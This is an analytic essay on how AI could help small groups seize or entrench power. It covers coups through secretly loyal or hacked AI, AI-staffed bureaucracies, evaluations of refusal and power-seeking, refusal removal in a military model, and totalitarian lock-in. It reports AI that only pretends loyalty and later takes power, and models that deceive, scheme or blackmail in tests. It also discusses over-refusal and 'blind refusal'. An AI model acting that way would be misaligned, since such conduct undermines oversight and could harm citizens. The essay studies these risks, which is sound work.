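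They found similar problems in democracies and other regimes, in different combinations, although they had expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ sharply between the two. Officials reused administrative data for policing, regulations left gaps, and staff ignored procedures that were supposed to keep a human in charge. Centralized systems, especially in security and military agencies, often escaped formal oversight. Where many organizations shared a system, it was hard to hold any one of them responsible.

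Shared systems also make it easier for the government to get access to cameras it doesn't own. If police departments and private customers let one another search their license-plate readers, an officer can follow a car through places where his own department has no cameras, without anyone having to build the national network that Patel priced.

Sania and colleagues chose their six cases partly because enough public information existed about them, so the cases can't show how common these failures are. Their evidence shows that democracies have adopted surveillance systems with weak safeguards, but not that those systems have reduced dissent there, and they didn't set out to measure whether people protested less.

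## Whether AI soldiers and officials would remove a check on rulers

A government that can identify every protester still needs police to arrest them, prosecutors to charge them and guards to hold them, and any of these people may refuse. Dwarkesh Patel and others who worry about AI and state power think the possibility of refusal restrains rulers more than most written rules do. They fear this restraint would disappear if AI took over these jobs.

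### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

According to Patel, the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because East German border guards would not shoot people trying to leave. He also gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel at a nuclear early-warning station, whose sensors showed five American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting an attack. Patel thinks the Soviet leadership would otherwise probably have retaliated, killing hundreds of millions of people.

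Both stories are a little more complicated. On the night the Wall opened, an East German official mistakenly announced that people could cross immediately. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of one Berlin crossing, repeatedly asked his superiors what to do, got no useful answer and opened the gate without permission. Petrov did contact his superiors, but told them that the system had malfunctioned, and they might have waited for other evidence before launching anything even if he had reported an attack. Still, each man departed from his instructions because he understood the situation better than the people who had written them, whereas a machine built to keep a gate shut or report every detected launch would have followed its instructions.

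Human refusal often fails. In June 1989, Chinese troops fired on crowds around Tiananmen Square even though one general, Xu Qinxian, had refused to lead his soldiers there. The government found other commanders. Rulers can usually replace one person who refuses, so they are restrained by the fear that many will refuse at once.

Political scientists have long studied rulers' dependence on their armed forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a November 2026 paper on how civilian governments could lose control of the AI they rely on, draws on several of them. Milan Svolik explains that rulers both need and fear their armed forces because an army that can put down an uprising can also remove the ruler. Naunihal Singh treats coups as a problem of coordination, in which each unit's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. Erica De Bruin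 studies governments that divide their forces among rival organizations to make a takeover harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests that dividing control of AI would help only if no single coalition could block every means of recovery.

Much depended on ordinary soldiers in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and officers later testified that they had held back from carrying out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

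### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one leader or small group above law and institutions. This loyalty can be open, since a president is already commander in chief and has a respectable reason to demand that military AI follow his orders. Davidson and his co-authors don't think AI will be this obedient by default, because legislators and the press would examine any system the army planned to use. But they expect leaders to push for obedience anyway, and to succeed most easily during a war or other emergency.

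An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the government while working for someone else, as a spy does. Executives of AI companies are the most likely source, because their own AI systems may soon do most of the work of developing new ones. An executive whose internal systems obeyed only him could have them build a hidden loyalty into their successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. According to the report, it would have been very difficult in 2025 to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. It could become easier if few human developers are left to notice, or if outside auditors have much weaker AI than the company they audit.

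The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, hacking or planning political strategy. Rising development costs or a single government project could cause this. So could caution, since a company that thinks a model is too dangerous to release will still use it internally. Anthropic already sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and does not make Mythos generally available. There are good reasons for such restrictions, but they become a problem if they don't apply to the people at the top.

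Each of these makes the others more likely. For example, a president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army and whether the systems already there would support him.

### How a sudden coup might happen

The report's main military example involves robots whose developer never settled whether they should put the law or the head of state first. Officials buy them to replace human soldiers during growing tension with another country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and everyone is rushing to deploy them before the rival does. He later gives an illegal order that would help him seize power, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. In this version, a coup could happen even if no one was planning one when the government bought the robots.

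A president could also take control of robots that were designed more carefully. In another example, the government has centralized AI development, and only a few officials, including the president, can use its best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks many of the military's systems at once. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature. The attack works partly because the same AI project designed most of the systems, so they share weaknesses.

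In one of the examples, which requires no robots, human officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few of their superiors hack it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right about coordination, this could be very effective, because officers who think the coup has won have little reason to resist it. It might also become possible sooner than the other two examples, since it requires only that an army trust a single source of advice too much.

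### How an elected leader might remove checks gradually

Most democracies that fail today fail because an elected leader weakens the institutions that could restrain him. Political scientists call this backsliding, and the report calls its most extreme result an executive coup.

In the example for government, a popular president announces that AI will replace staff throughout the executive branch. He demands that the systems put his directives first and include only minimal checks on whether an action is legal. Newspapers object and some officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it. People who might have leaked a document or delayed an improper order no longer work there. Their absence would matter most in institutions that exist to restrain the president, such as an electoral commission.

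The president can then do much more with powers he already has. Cheap AI labor would ease the shortage of staff that limits law enforcement and surveillance, so he could enforce minor rules strictly against opponents and leave supporters alone. In the report's longer example, he also uses AI to run unusually effective election campaigns. His systems then carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, which gives him an excuse to claim emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, no one can stop him.

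Some of these steps would be crimes, but many would be legal or arguably legal, so officials and courts would have trouble deciding when to resist. A sudden coup is obviously illegal. But a gradual takeover takes years, which gives opponents several elections and lawsuits in which to stop it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an existing dictator could build a totally loyal automated army and police force and use them to suppress uprisings. This would not require a coup or the failure of a democracy.

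### How close current AI is to these scenarios

The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working around the clock.

As of December 2026, AI has reached this level in some kinds of intellectual work but not in physical work. Frontier models have solved famous mathematical problems, write most of the leading companies' code and find many software vulnerabilities. But no army has robots that can do everything an infantry soldier does, so the scenarios with robot troops are still some way off.

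AI is much closer to replacing officials than soldiers. In March, Boaz Barak wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that existing models were arguably at or near the level needed to automate much of a tax agency's work. He thinks that because the state already has a monopoly on violence, a leader could misuse an AI bureaucracy without advances in robotics or AI as capable as a Nobel laureate. If so, replacing human officials is a more urgent concern than replacing human soldiers, even though robot armies get more attention.

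### A tax agency staffed by AI

Barak imagines that AI has replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and that the agency's leaders want to investigate their political enemies. He makes the example harder by supposing that every AI agent is well behaved and would refuse to persecute anyone.

Suppose a million tax returns contain irregularities serious enough to justify an audit, but the agency has time for only 5,000. If 5% of the million taxpayers donated to the opposition party, a random selection would include about 250 donors. The director instead selects only donors and gives each file to a separate AI agent. Every agent does its job properly, finding a real irregularity, applying the correct rule and treating the taxpayer politely, but none can see that the other 4,999 people being audited also donated to the opposition.

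A human auditor would also see only some of the files. But as Barak points out, the auditor goes home and reads the news. She might recognize a few names, or hear colleagues complain about similar cases. An AI agent may start each task with no memory of any other and stop when the task is done.

History suggests that a refusal by the official who sees the whole list of targets matters more than refusals by the staff below. In 1972 John Dean, a White House lawyer, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, who agreed that he should do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his safe, so ordinary auditors never had to decide whether to comply. An AI-staffed agency would still have a commissioner, but a president could choose one more loyal than Walters, and that person would no longer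 need thousands of human subordinates to keep quiet.

A bias this large would be easy to detect with the right records. Even if the director included only 500 donors, that would be twice the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance. An outside inspector would need the full list of audits, a list of donors and the authority to compare them. An agency could also give this information to the auditing agents, but then every agent would have access to data on citizens' political activity, which could itself be abused.

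### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

The main reply to these fears is that AI need not obey blindly. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that AI agents with coercive government powers should refuse to break a core set of laws, including the constitution and criminal law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the person in charge and would break the law whenever that helped him.

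O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan illustrate the difference with Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, from her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human members of the team would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. No one can imprison an AI agent, so its respect for the law has to come from its training. They suggest that Congress should fund a government agency's AI agents only if the agency first shows, by an agreed test, that the agents will refuse unlawful orders.

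Patel asks who should decide what moral convictions AI soldiers have, given that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". Relying on the law is a partial answer, because legislatures have already written the rules, courts settle disagreements about them, and a company doesn't have to impose its own morality on the army.

But somebody still has to decide how the AI should interpret the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 scholars discussed this and other problems with the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. They asked, for example, whether such an AI should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey, since even people who approve of speed limits dislike perfect enforcement. The AI could predict what a court would decide. That works reasonably well for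 settled law, but a coup is likely to involve an order that no court has considered.

The president's role makes this much harder. He interprets the law for the executive branch, and his lawyers would presumably say his orders were legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could still require AI agents to follow the law, but they say the constitutional question needs more research. If the agents had to accept the president's interpretation, they would restrain junior officials much better than they restrained him.

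An AI can also misjudge an order because it has the wrong facts. A general might tell his robots that terrorists had seized the legislature, and based on that report, an order to storm the building could seem lawful. Human soldiers can be fooled too, but they can look around or phone someone they trust, and it is hard to deceive thousands of them for long. Identical AI systems that receive the same false report may all make the same mistake.

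Following the law would not have helped in Berlin, either. East German law restricted travel to the West, so a strictly lawful guard would have kept the gate closed until his superiors authorized him to open it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) describe a similar problem, "blind refusal", in current models. Models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or an illegitimate authority imposed them. An AI army that follows the law could therefore protect a democracy from an illegal coup and later enforce the laws of whoever took power by other means.

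Simpler rules might be safer for military systems. The Forethought report tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, leaving human soldiers solely responsible for handling any domestic uprising. A robot could follow this rule without having to resolve a constitutional crisis, and a government could test whether it does so more easily than it could test general respect for the law. The robot would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders. The report also recommends a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. The switch would need strong protection, because an enemy who got hold of it could disable the army.

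### Whether a military would accept AI that can refuse

Patel expects a model with its own sense of right and wrong to alarm the military even more than a supplier with usage restrictions. His view gained some support in September, when an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion and cited Claude's refusals of government requests as one reason to treat the company as a risk.

Some developers of military AI want no refusals at all. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) complain that safety training makes models decline legitimate questions about violence, terrorism and weapons from soldiers who may be in danger. They tested 31 public models and three military ones for refusals, and edited a military version of one of OpenAI's open models to suppress its refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage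 points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

That result is a reason to doubt that trained refusals would stop a coup. A government that has a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals cheaply with very little loss of usefulness. If the supplier runs the model itself, the government can't do this alone, but it then faces the problem in Patel's Starlink example.

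*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models apply military rules, also counts a refusal as a failure. Refusals were rare, at most 1.7% of questions, but they tended to occur on serious matters such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. An officer who asks what the law allows needs an answer, and a model that declines to explain the rules may make a violation more likely. Declining to explain the rules is different from refusing an unlawful order, which armies already expect of human soldiers. A military could reasonably demand that its AI answer every such question and still refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

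The distinction should make law-following AI easier for commanders to accept, but they may doubt that developers can achieve it. An AI that wrongly refuses to return fire could get people killed. Current military AI simply follows instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping it within the law, and a general might prefer to keep that arrangement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that competition will push militaries away from it, because keeping human operators will look irresponsible when AI is faster and cheaper. The paper suggests that countries should want even their adversaries to keep people in control of weapons.

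### What current models refuse to do

In March 2026 Andrew Hall published *The Dictatorship Eval*, which he describes as the first systematic test of how frontier models respond to authoritarian requests. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past dictatorships, such as building a system to identify protest organizers or rigging a court reform to end judicial independence. He wrote the requests at six levels, each harder to recognize as authoritarian than the last, and tried them on five models. Other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance.

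Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five complied somewhat more often when requests used euphemisms. At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to software whose files clearly showed its authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose.

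The software result is the most relevant to Barak's tax agency. Barak's agents could not have known the purpose of their work, whereas Hall's models were given the evidence and mostly did not act on it. The grades are less certain than they look, because Hall had not yet compared them with human judgments. It is also not always clear what a model should do, since, as Hall points out, a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest official or a repressive one.

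Anthropic has since added a measure of this to its own testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes about 2,600 sessions in which another AI tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic uses them to measure, among other things, the model's willingness to help undermine democracy, for example by planning a coup or tampering with an election. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the new model had improved and that Anthropic was also using his test in training. Anthropic says only that his work inspired the measure. If Hall is right about the training, better scores may partly reflect practice on similar questions. He wants to keep future scenarios secret for that reason.

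In October, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) published *PowerBench*, a larger study that tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 that shift no power but that models still tend to refuse. None of the power requests mentioned an illegal or violent method, so a model could object only to the goal.

| What the user wants | Average share refused |
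|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power but often draws refusals | 20.3% |

Models refused to help take power from an individual 13.8% of the time and from a whole society 41.3% of the time. They seem to treat taking power from a society as more serious, though they still helped with most such requests. That is less alarming than it sounds, because some requests to take power are proper, such as a candidate's request for help defeating the governing party. The study also counted partial help as help, and the models answered with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might behave differently in normal use.

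Martorell and colleagues found that a user who claimed to be an AI agent was refused more often than a human with the same request. For requests to take power, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could be useful if orders in an automated army passed from one AI to another and the receiving system could identify their source.

In all these tests, the researcher acted as an ordinary user. A president or chief executive could also change the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation starts. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, found that a simple set of authoritarian instructions made 15 of 17 models promote authoritarian attitudes more. A leader could also claim to have permission. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its Opus 5 model to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

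The developer can also use a version that never learned to refuse. Anthropic asked such a version of Mythos 5.1 to run a simulated social media campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. It scored a median of 29.5 out of 32, up from 24 for the comparable version of Mythos 5, although real people might be harder to influence than simulated voters. The finished model refused the task, so only the additional training kept customers from using an ability the model already had. Hall concludes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's own safeguards, so other institutions have to restrain them.

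### Reasons to think coups would remain hard

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October analysis of catastrophic risks, cautions that concentrated power does not by itself lead to permanent loss of control, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The Forethought scenarios partly do this, but they tend to assume that the plotters have excellent AI and everyone else has little. Davidson and his co-authors agree that if everyone had access to the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. Their argument is therefore much weaker if rival companies, courts and opposition parties all have good models.

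A partly automated army would also still contain many armed people. A president with a few thousand loyal robots could seize a capital, but he would have to hold it against human units that refused to join him. His robots would need electricity, repairs and ammunition, and workers who could go on strike would provide much of this. The report argues that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, and that AI could eventually do the supply work as well. The point about coups is convincing, since most soldiers don't want to start a civil war. Replacing the supply workers depends on automating much of the economy, which would take longer than automating a tax agency.

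A ruler with an AI army might no longer fear his generals, but he may have good reason to fear the engineers who update his robots. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI makes the state more capable but leaves its leader reliant on the AI agents and the companies that provide them. That reliance would do little to protect citizens, though, if the company employing the engineers seeks power for itself.

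Other critics are more worried that the AI itself would disobey. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI do what its developers intend. If they are right, a dictator's robot army would not stay loyal to him for long. The Forethought paper acknowledges that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself.

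How developers should train AI depends on whether misuse by a president or a misaligned system is the larger danger. Strict obedience makes it easier for people to correct a system that has gone wrong, but also easier for a president to misuse it. An AI with firm values might refuse to help him, as Patel hopes, but it would be more dangerous if those values were mistaken. Some protections guard against both dangers. If several officials had to approve any large deployment of military AI, and a separate group held a working off-switch, neither a president nor a misaligned system could easily use the army alone.

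## The dystopian outcomes analysts describe, and whether they could last

The most repressive regimes of the twentieth century typically lasted a few decades, and all of them depended on soldiers, police and officials who could lose faith in their leaders. A regime that ran on AI would depend on far fewer people. Several writers have described how such a regime might begin, and some think it could last for thousands of years. Showing that it could last that long is much harder, because AI would have to remove every weakness that brought earlier regimes down.

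### Amodei's four tools of control

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described how a government could use AI to control its own citizens and perhaps the rest of the world. Fortune (2026) dates the essay to 26 January, a month before he refused the Pentagon's final terms. The essay assumes AI models that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a government could do if it owned one.

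Such a government could build an army of millions or billions of armed drones. Each would carry its own AI, and a more powerful system would coordinate them. Amodei thinks this army could defeat any other and could also follow every citizen of its own country around.

Its surveillance would go well beyond analyzing records. He writes that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and then make sense of all the world's electronic communications. The government could use it to list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and crush pockets of disloyalty before they grew.

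He fears personalized propaganda. An AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually reshape all of that person's opinions, and he thinks a government could brainwash many or even most people this way. He points to the strong hold chatbots already have on some users, such as those who treat one as a girlfriend. These cases are weak evidence that a government could convert most of its population to an ideology, so propaganda is the most speculative of the four tools he describes.

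The remaining tool is strategic advice from an AI that Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. The AI could work out how a ruler should use the drones, surveillance and propaganda, and could probably come up with methods that Amodei hasn't thought of.

Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy from turning its army and spies on its own people, but AI tools need so few operators that officials might get around these safeguards. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He ranks undemocratic countries with large datacenters third and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

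His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice under strict safeguards because they have legitimate uses. His main worry about them is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

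Anthropic took a narrower position than this in its dispute with the Pentagon. It insisted on two restrictions and left propaganda to existing law, although Amodei had called propaganda a bright red line a month earlier.

### How a few people could take control while elections continue

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours and updated in December 2025, describes a scenario in which power becomes concentrated without anyone needing to stage a coup. In 2029, a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds a model that does AI research as well as human scientists. Each model then helps build a better one, and progress becomes extremely fast. Chinese developers are only months behind, so the US government merges all American AI development into a secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data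 analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models are secretly biased toward Apex, but other people's models are too weak to detect the bias. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, hear that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the companies' executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to because they already get the decisions they want.

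Hadshar described a similar outcome in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In that outcome, candidates still compete for votes by offering material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People go along with it because they are getting richer.

She thinks wealth, control of information and outright seizures of power would reinforce one another. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labor. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to its owners, and governments would collect most of their taxes from a few companies. Governments would then have less to gain from keeping their citizens healthy, educated and content. This might not be decisive, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one even though oil gives its government a large income that doesn't depend on most people's work.

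Voters could still elect politicians who promised to restrain the companies, but only if they knew what was happening. Hadshar says researchers have studied this part of the problem least, and her story depends heavily on it. If one court, newspaper or rival company had a model good enough to audit the council's advisers, it could expose their bias. The secret national project makes that less likely by putting all the best models in one place.

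In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a small lead could also become a large one because AI could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that century took five years, a one-year lead over rivals would be equivalent to a 20-year lead at the old pace. In a war, that could matter as much as American precision weapons did against Iraq in 1991.

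A technological lead could also become an economic one. A country that grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough would eventually own nearly everything, and Hadshar says it might also claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them. But she thinks the country would have to start with more than half of world output, and no country has more than about a quarter today. It would also have to give up much of its foreign trade and keep its technology from spreading. Factions inside the country might later use the same strategy against one another.

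### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, developers race ahead with AI that only pretends to share their goals, and it eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and make the AI obedient, which leaves a small committee in control of it. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview about the scenario, the committee consists of the president, the president's appointees and the AI company's chief executive. Rodriguez and Cox this year described this ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

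The committee can become all-powerful without planning a takeover. It forms because someone has to supervise a dangerous technology during an emergency, and it becomes all-powerful when the safety work succeeds, because the AI then reliably follows instructions. If no one has decided in advance whose instructions it should follow, the people already supervising it will probably decide, and they have little reason to choose anyone but themselves.

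This ending assumes that superintelligence arrives quickly, that one company is well ahead, and that Congress and the courts don't take control of the committee in time. The committee's members might restrain one another, but citizens would have to trust them to keep doing so.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo's group has since proposed a different course, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan relies on a deal that the United States and China could each verify. The plan would also keep the changes reversible, which directly addresses the danger of the committee. But it depends on the two governments trusting each other's inspections for more than a decade.

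### What today's AI could already do

These scenarios require very different levels of AI. The table compares them with what AI could do in December 2026.

| Outcome | What AI would have to do | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| A government lists its critics from records it already has | Read, summarize and match data cheaply | It can do this now |
| AI companions convert most of a population | Change firmly held opinions on a huge scale | Many people confide in chatbots, but mass conversion is speculative |
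| A drone army controls a country | Operate enormous numbers of weapons reliably without people | Partly autonomous drones are in use, but no army can replace its infantry |
| A few executives control an elected government | Replace most workers and hide its loyalties from auditors | AI does much of the coding at leading companies, but most work still needs people |
| A committee controls superintelligence | Surpass people at almost everything and reliably obey | AI surpasses most people at some intellectual work, and its obedience is unreliable |
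| A regime lasts for thousands of years | Run a country and keep the same goals without human help | It cannot do this |

Hadshar cites a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, that gives a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would be far from an army that could control a country, but better surveillance doesn't require autonomous weapons. A government that already has an obedient police force could use today's models to make that force more effective.

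### Why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived

A totalitarian state demands complete subservience from everyone in it. The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether such states collapsed quickly because of their nature or because of luck. In a 2005 digest of his argument on Econlib, he pointed out that Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live more normal lives and moved toward a market economy.

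War ended the German regime, but the other two softened from within after their founders died. Caplan therefore thinks that how long totalitarianism can last depends mainly on succession. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a reader summarizes his explanation as a "loss of nerve" among the Soviet rulers who followed Stalin, ending with Mikhail Gorbachev. On this view, Soviet rule could have continued if later leaders had been as ruthless as the founders.

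Caplan connects this loss of belief to the example of freer countries. A totalitarian state that competes with them has to learn from them, so it exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. If it isolates those leaders, it falls behind. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals, so Caplan considers movement toward world government the main political danger.

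China and North Korea complicate the argument. China's rulers gave up much of Mao's program but kept the party in power, so leaders can lose faith in a doctrine without losing control. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, even though the country has fallen far behind South Korea. The regime has also isolated its people unusually well, which fits Caplan's point about outside influence.

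### Whether AI could solve the problem of succession

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. They start from the fact that people can copy digital information almost perfectly. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing before the next check. If a system keeps three independent copies and restores the value that at least two of them share, an error survives only if at least two copies change before the same check, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion.

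Something must also act on the stored goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think AI could do this in place of successors, who might have goals of their own. If an AI began to behave differently, the institution could restart it from an earlier version. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could give an AI control of the army, the police and the surveillance system, and order it to keep moving itself to new hardware as the old machines wore out.

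Giving an AI an exact copy of a ruler's goals would remove the problem of succession if it worked, but the AI would still have to interpret those goals. If a ruler told it to protect the nation, it would have to decide centuries later who belonged to the nation. A more detailed record of his values would help, but he could not anticipate every question. The AI might preserve a harsh government that its founder would barely recognize.

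*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be technically possible. Its central case assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A dictator who controlled only one country would start from a much weaker position.

Even some people who take lock-in seriously consider it a weak part of the case for the "most important century". In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky admits that his earlier discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing technical argument, but no one can test whether a political system would last a million years.

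### Disloyal insiders and misinformed rulers

A dictator would have to survive long enough to hand power to his machines, and the people closest to him could stop him. According to Forking Paths' *How Tyrants Fall*, dictators often purge their armies to prevent this. Idi Amin murdered an estimated two-thirds of Uganda's army. The few engineers and ministers who could change an AI army's instructions would be easier to watch than a human army, but could do more damage if the ruler missed a disloyal one.

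The handover would make these conflicts worse. A minister who expects to inherit power has a strong reason to stop an AI from taking it forever. A committee like the one in *AI 2027* could also split, because each member might fear that another would take sole control. Caplan, writing on Econlib, thinks George Orwell "grossly underrated" such conflicts within the ruling party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and expects them to destabilize most totalitarian regimes.

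*Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* argues that Orwell's novel has led people to assume, without evidence, that dictatorships are stable. Orwell also wrongly predicted that British democracy would not survive the Second World War. This is a good reason to distrust the novel as a forecast, but the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is based on how computers store information, so it could hold even if Orwell was wrong.

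Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. But Mao stayed in power until he died in 1976, so bad information does not necessarily bring a regime down.

AI could give a ruler better information by reading records that frightened officials would have falsified. But it could also, like those officials, tell him what he wants to hear. Amodei lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the faults developers have seen in current models, and a ruler who retrained his models whenever they criticized him would make it worse. He would also learn less from surveillance as people got better at hiding their opinions. The resulting mistakes would be most dangerous to him if he had strong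 rivals who could exploit them.

### Rebellion at home and competition abroad

Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would have no effect if AI did all the economic and military work. This would remove one of the main reasons past regimes collapsed. A strike could still hurt a government that had automated only its offices and police.

Poverty is a less reliable protection against a lasting dictatorship. In an Econlib post from the same book discussion, Caplan argues that communist regimes gave poor incentives to make consumer goods but good ones in areas they cared about, such as the military and the secret police. A ruler with AI workers could neglect his citizens and still afford to control them. Losing access to foreign chips and ideas through isolation would hurt him more.

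Foreign rivals are a stronger obstacle, but Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country that tried to conquer the world with AI, as some people expect. He thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also gain control abroad through surveillance and propaganda, without giving its victims a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that none of this may be feasible.

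Better defenses could help too, but Amodei thinks they would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He therefore worries most about a country whose AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. For now, several American companies and their Chinese rivals compete closely enough that no country has such a lead.

A stable balance between rival powers might still leave the people inside each country repressed. Amodei fears a world divided into repressive blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no bloc can conquer another and no population can rebel. 80,000 Hours describes a less extreme version in which one large country entrenches its rulers with technology it has bought, copied or stolen. That country would not need to conquer the world, and this seems the most plausible way for AI to make repression last much longer.

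Caplan's argument gives some hope for these cases, because the example of freer countries could still weaken the rulers' commitment. AI might reduce that effect, because if it could study foreign science and weapons for the regime, fewer officials would have to travel, read foreign newspapers or meet anyone who lived differently.

### Whether the AI would stay obedient

A dictator who relied on AI to stay in power would need it to obey more reliably than current models do. The *AI 2027* interview that TubeGraph summarized treats the ending in which AI deceives its developers as the more likely one. Amodei rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, but he notes that models have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests.

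Permanent rule makes this problem much harder. While the dictator is alive, his engineers can correct an AI that misunderstands him. But to make it ignore every later attempt to change its goals, he has to remove that ability, and any mistake they missed will remain. The AI would also face situations that nobody could have tested. Hadshar suggests that fear of disobedient AI could make power-seekers less willing to use it, though a ruler about to lose a war or an election might take the risk.

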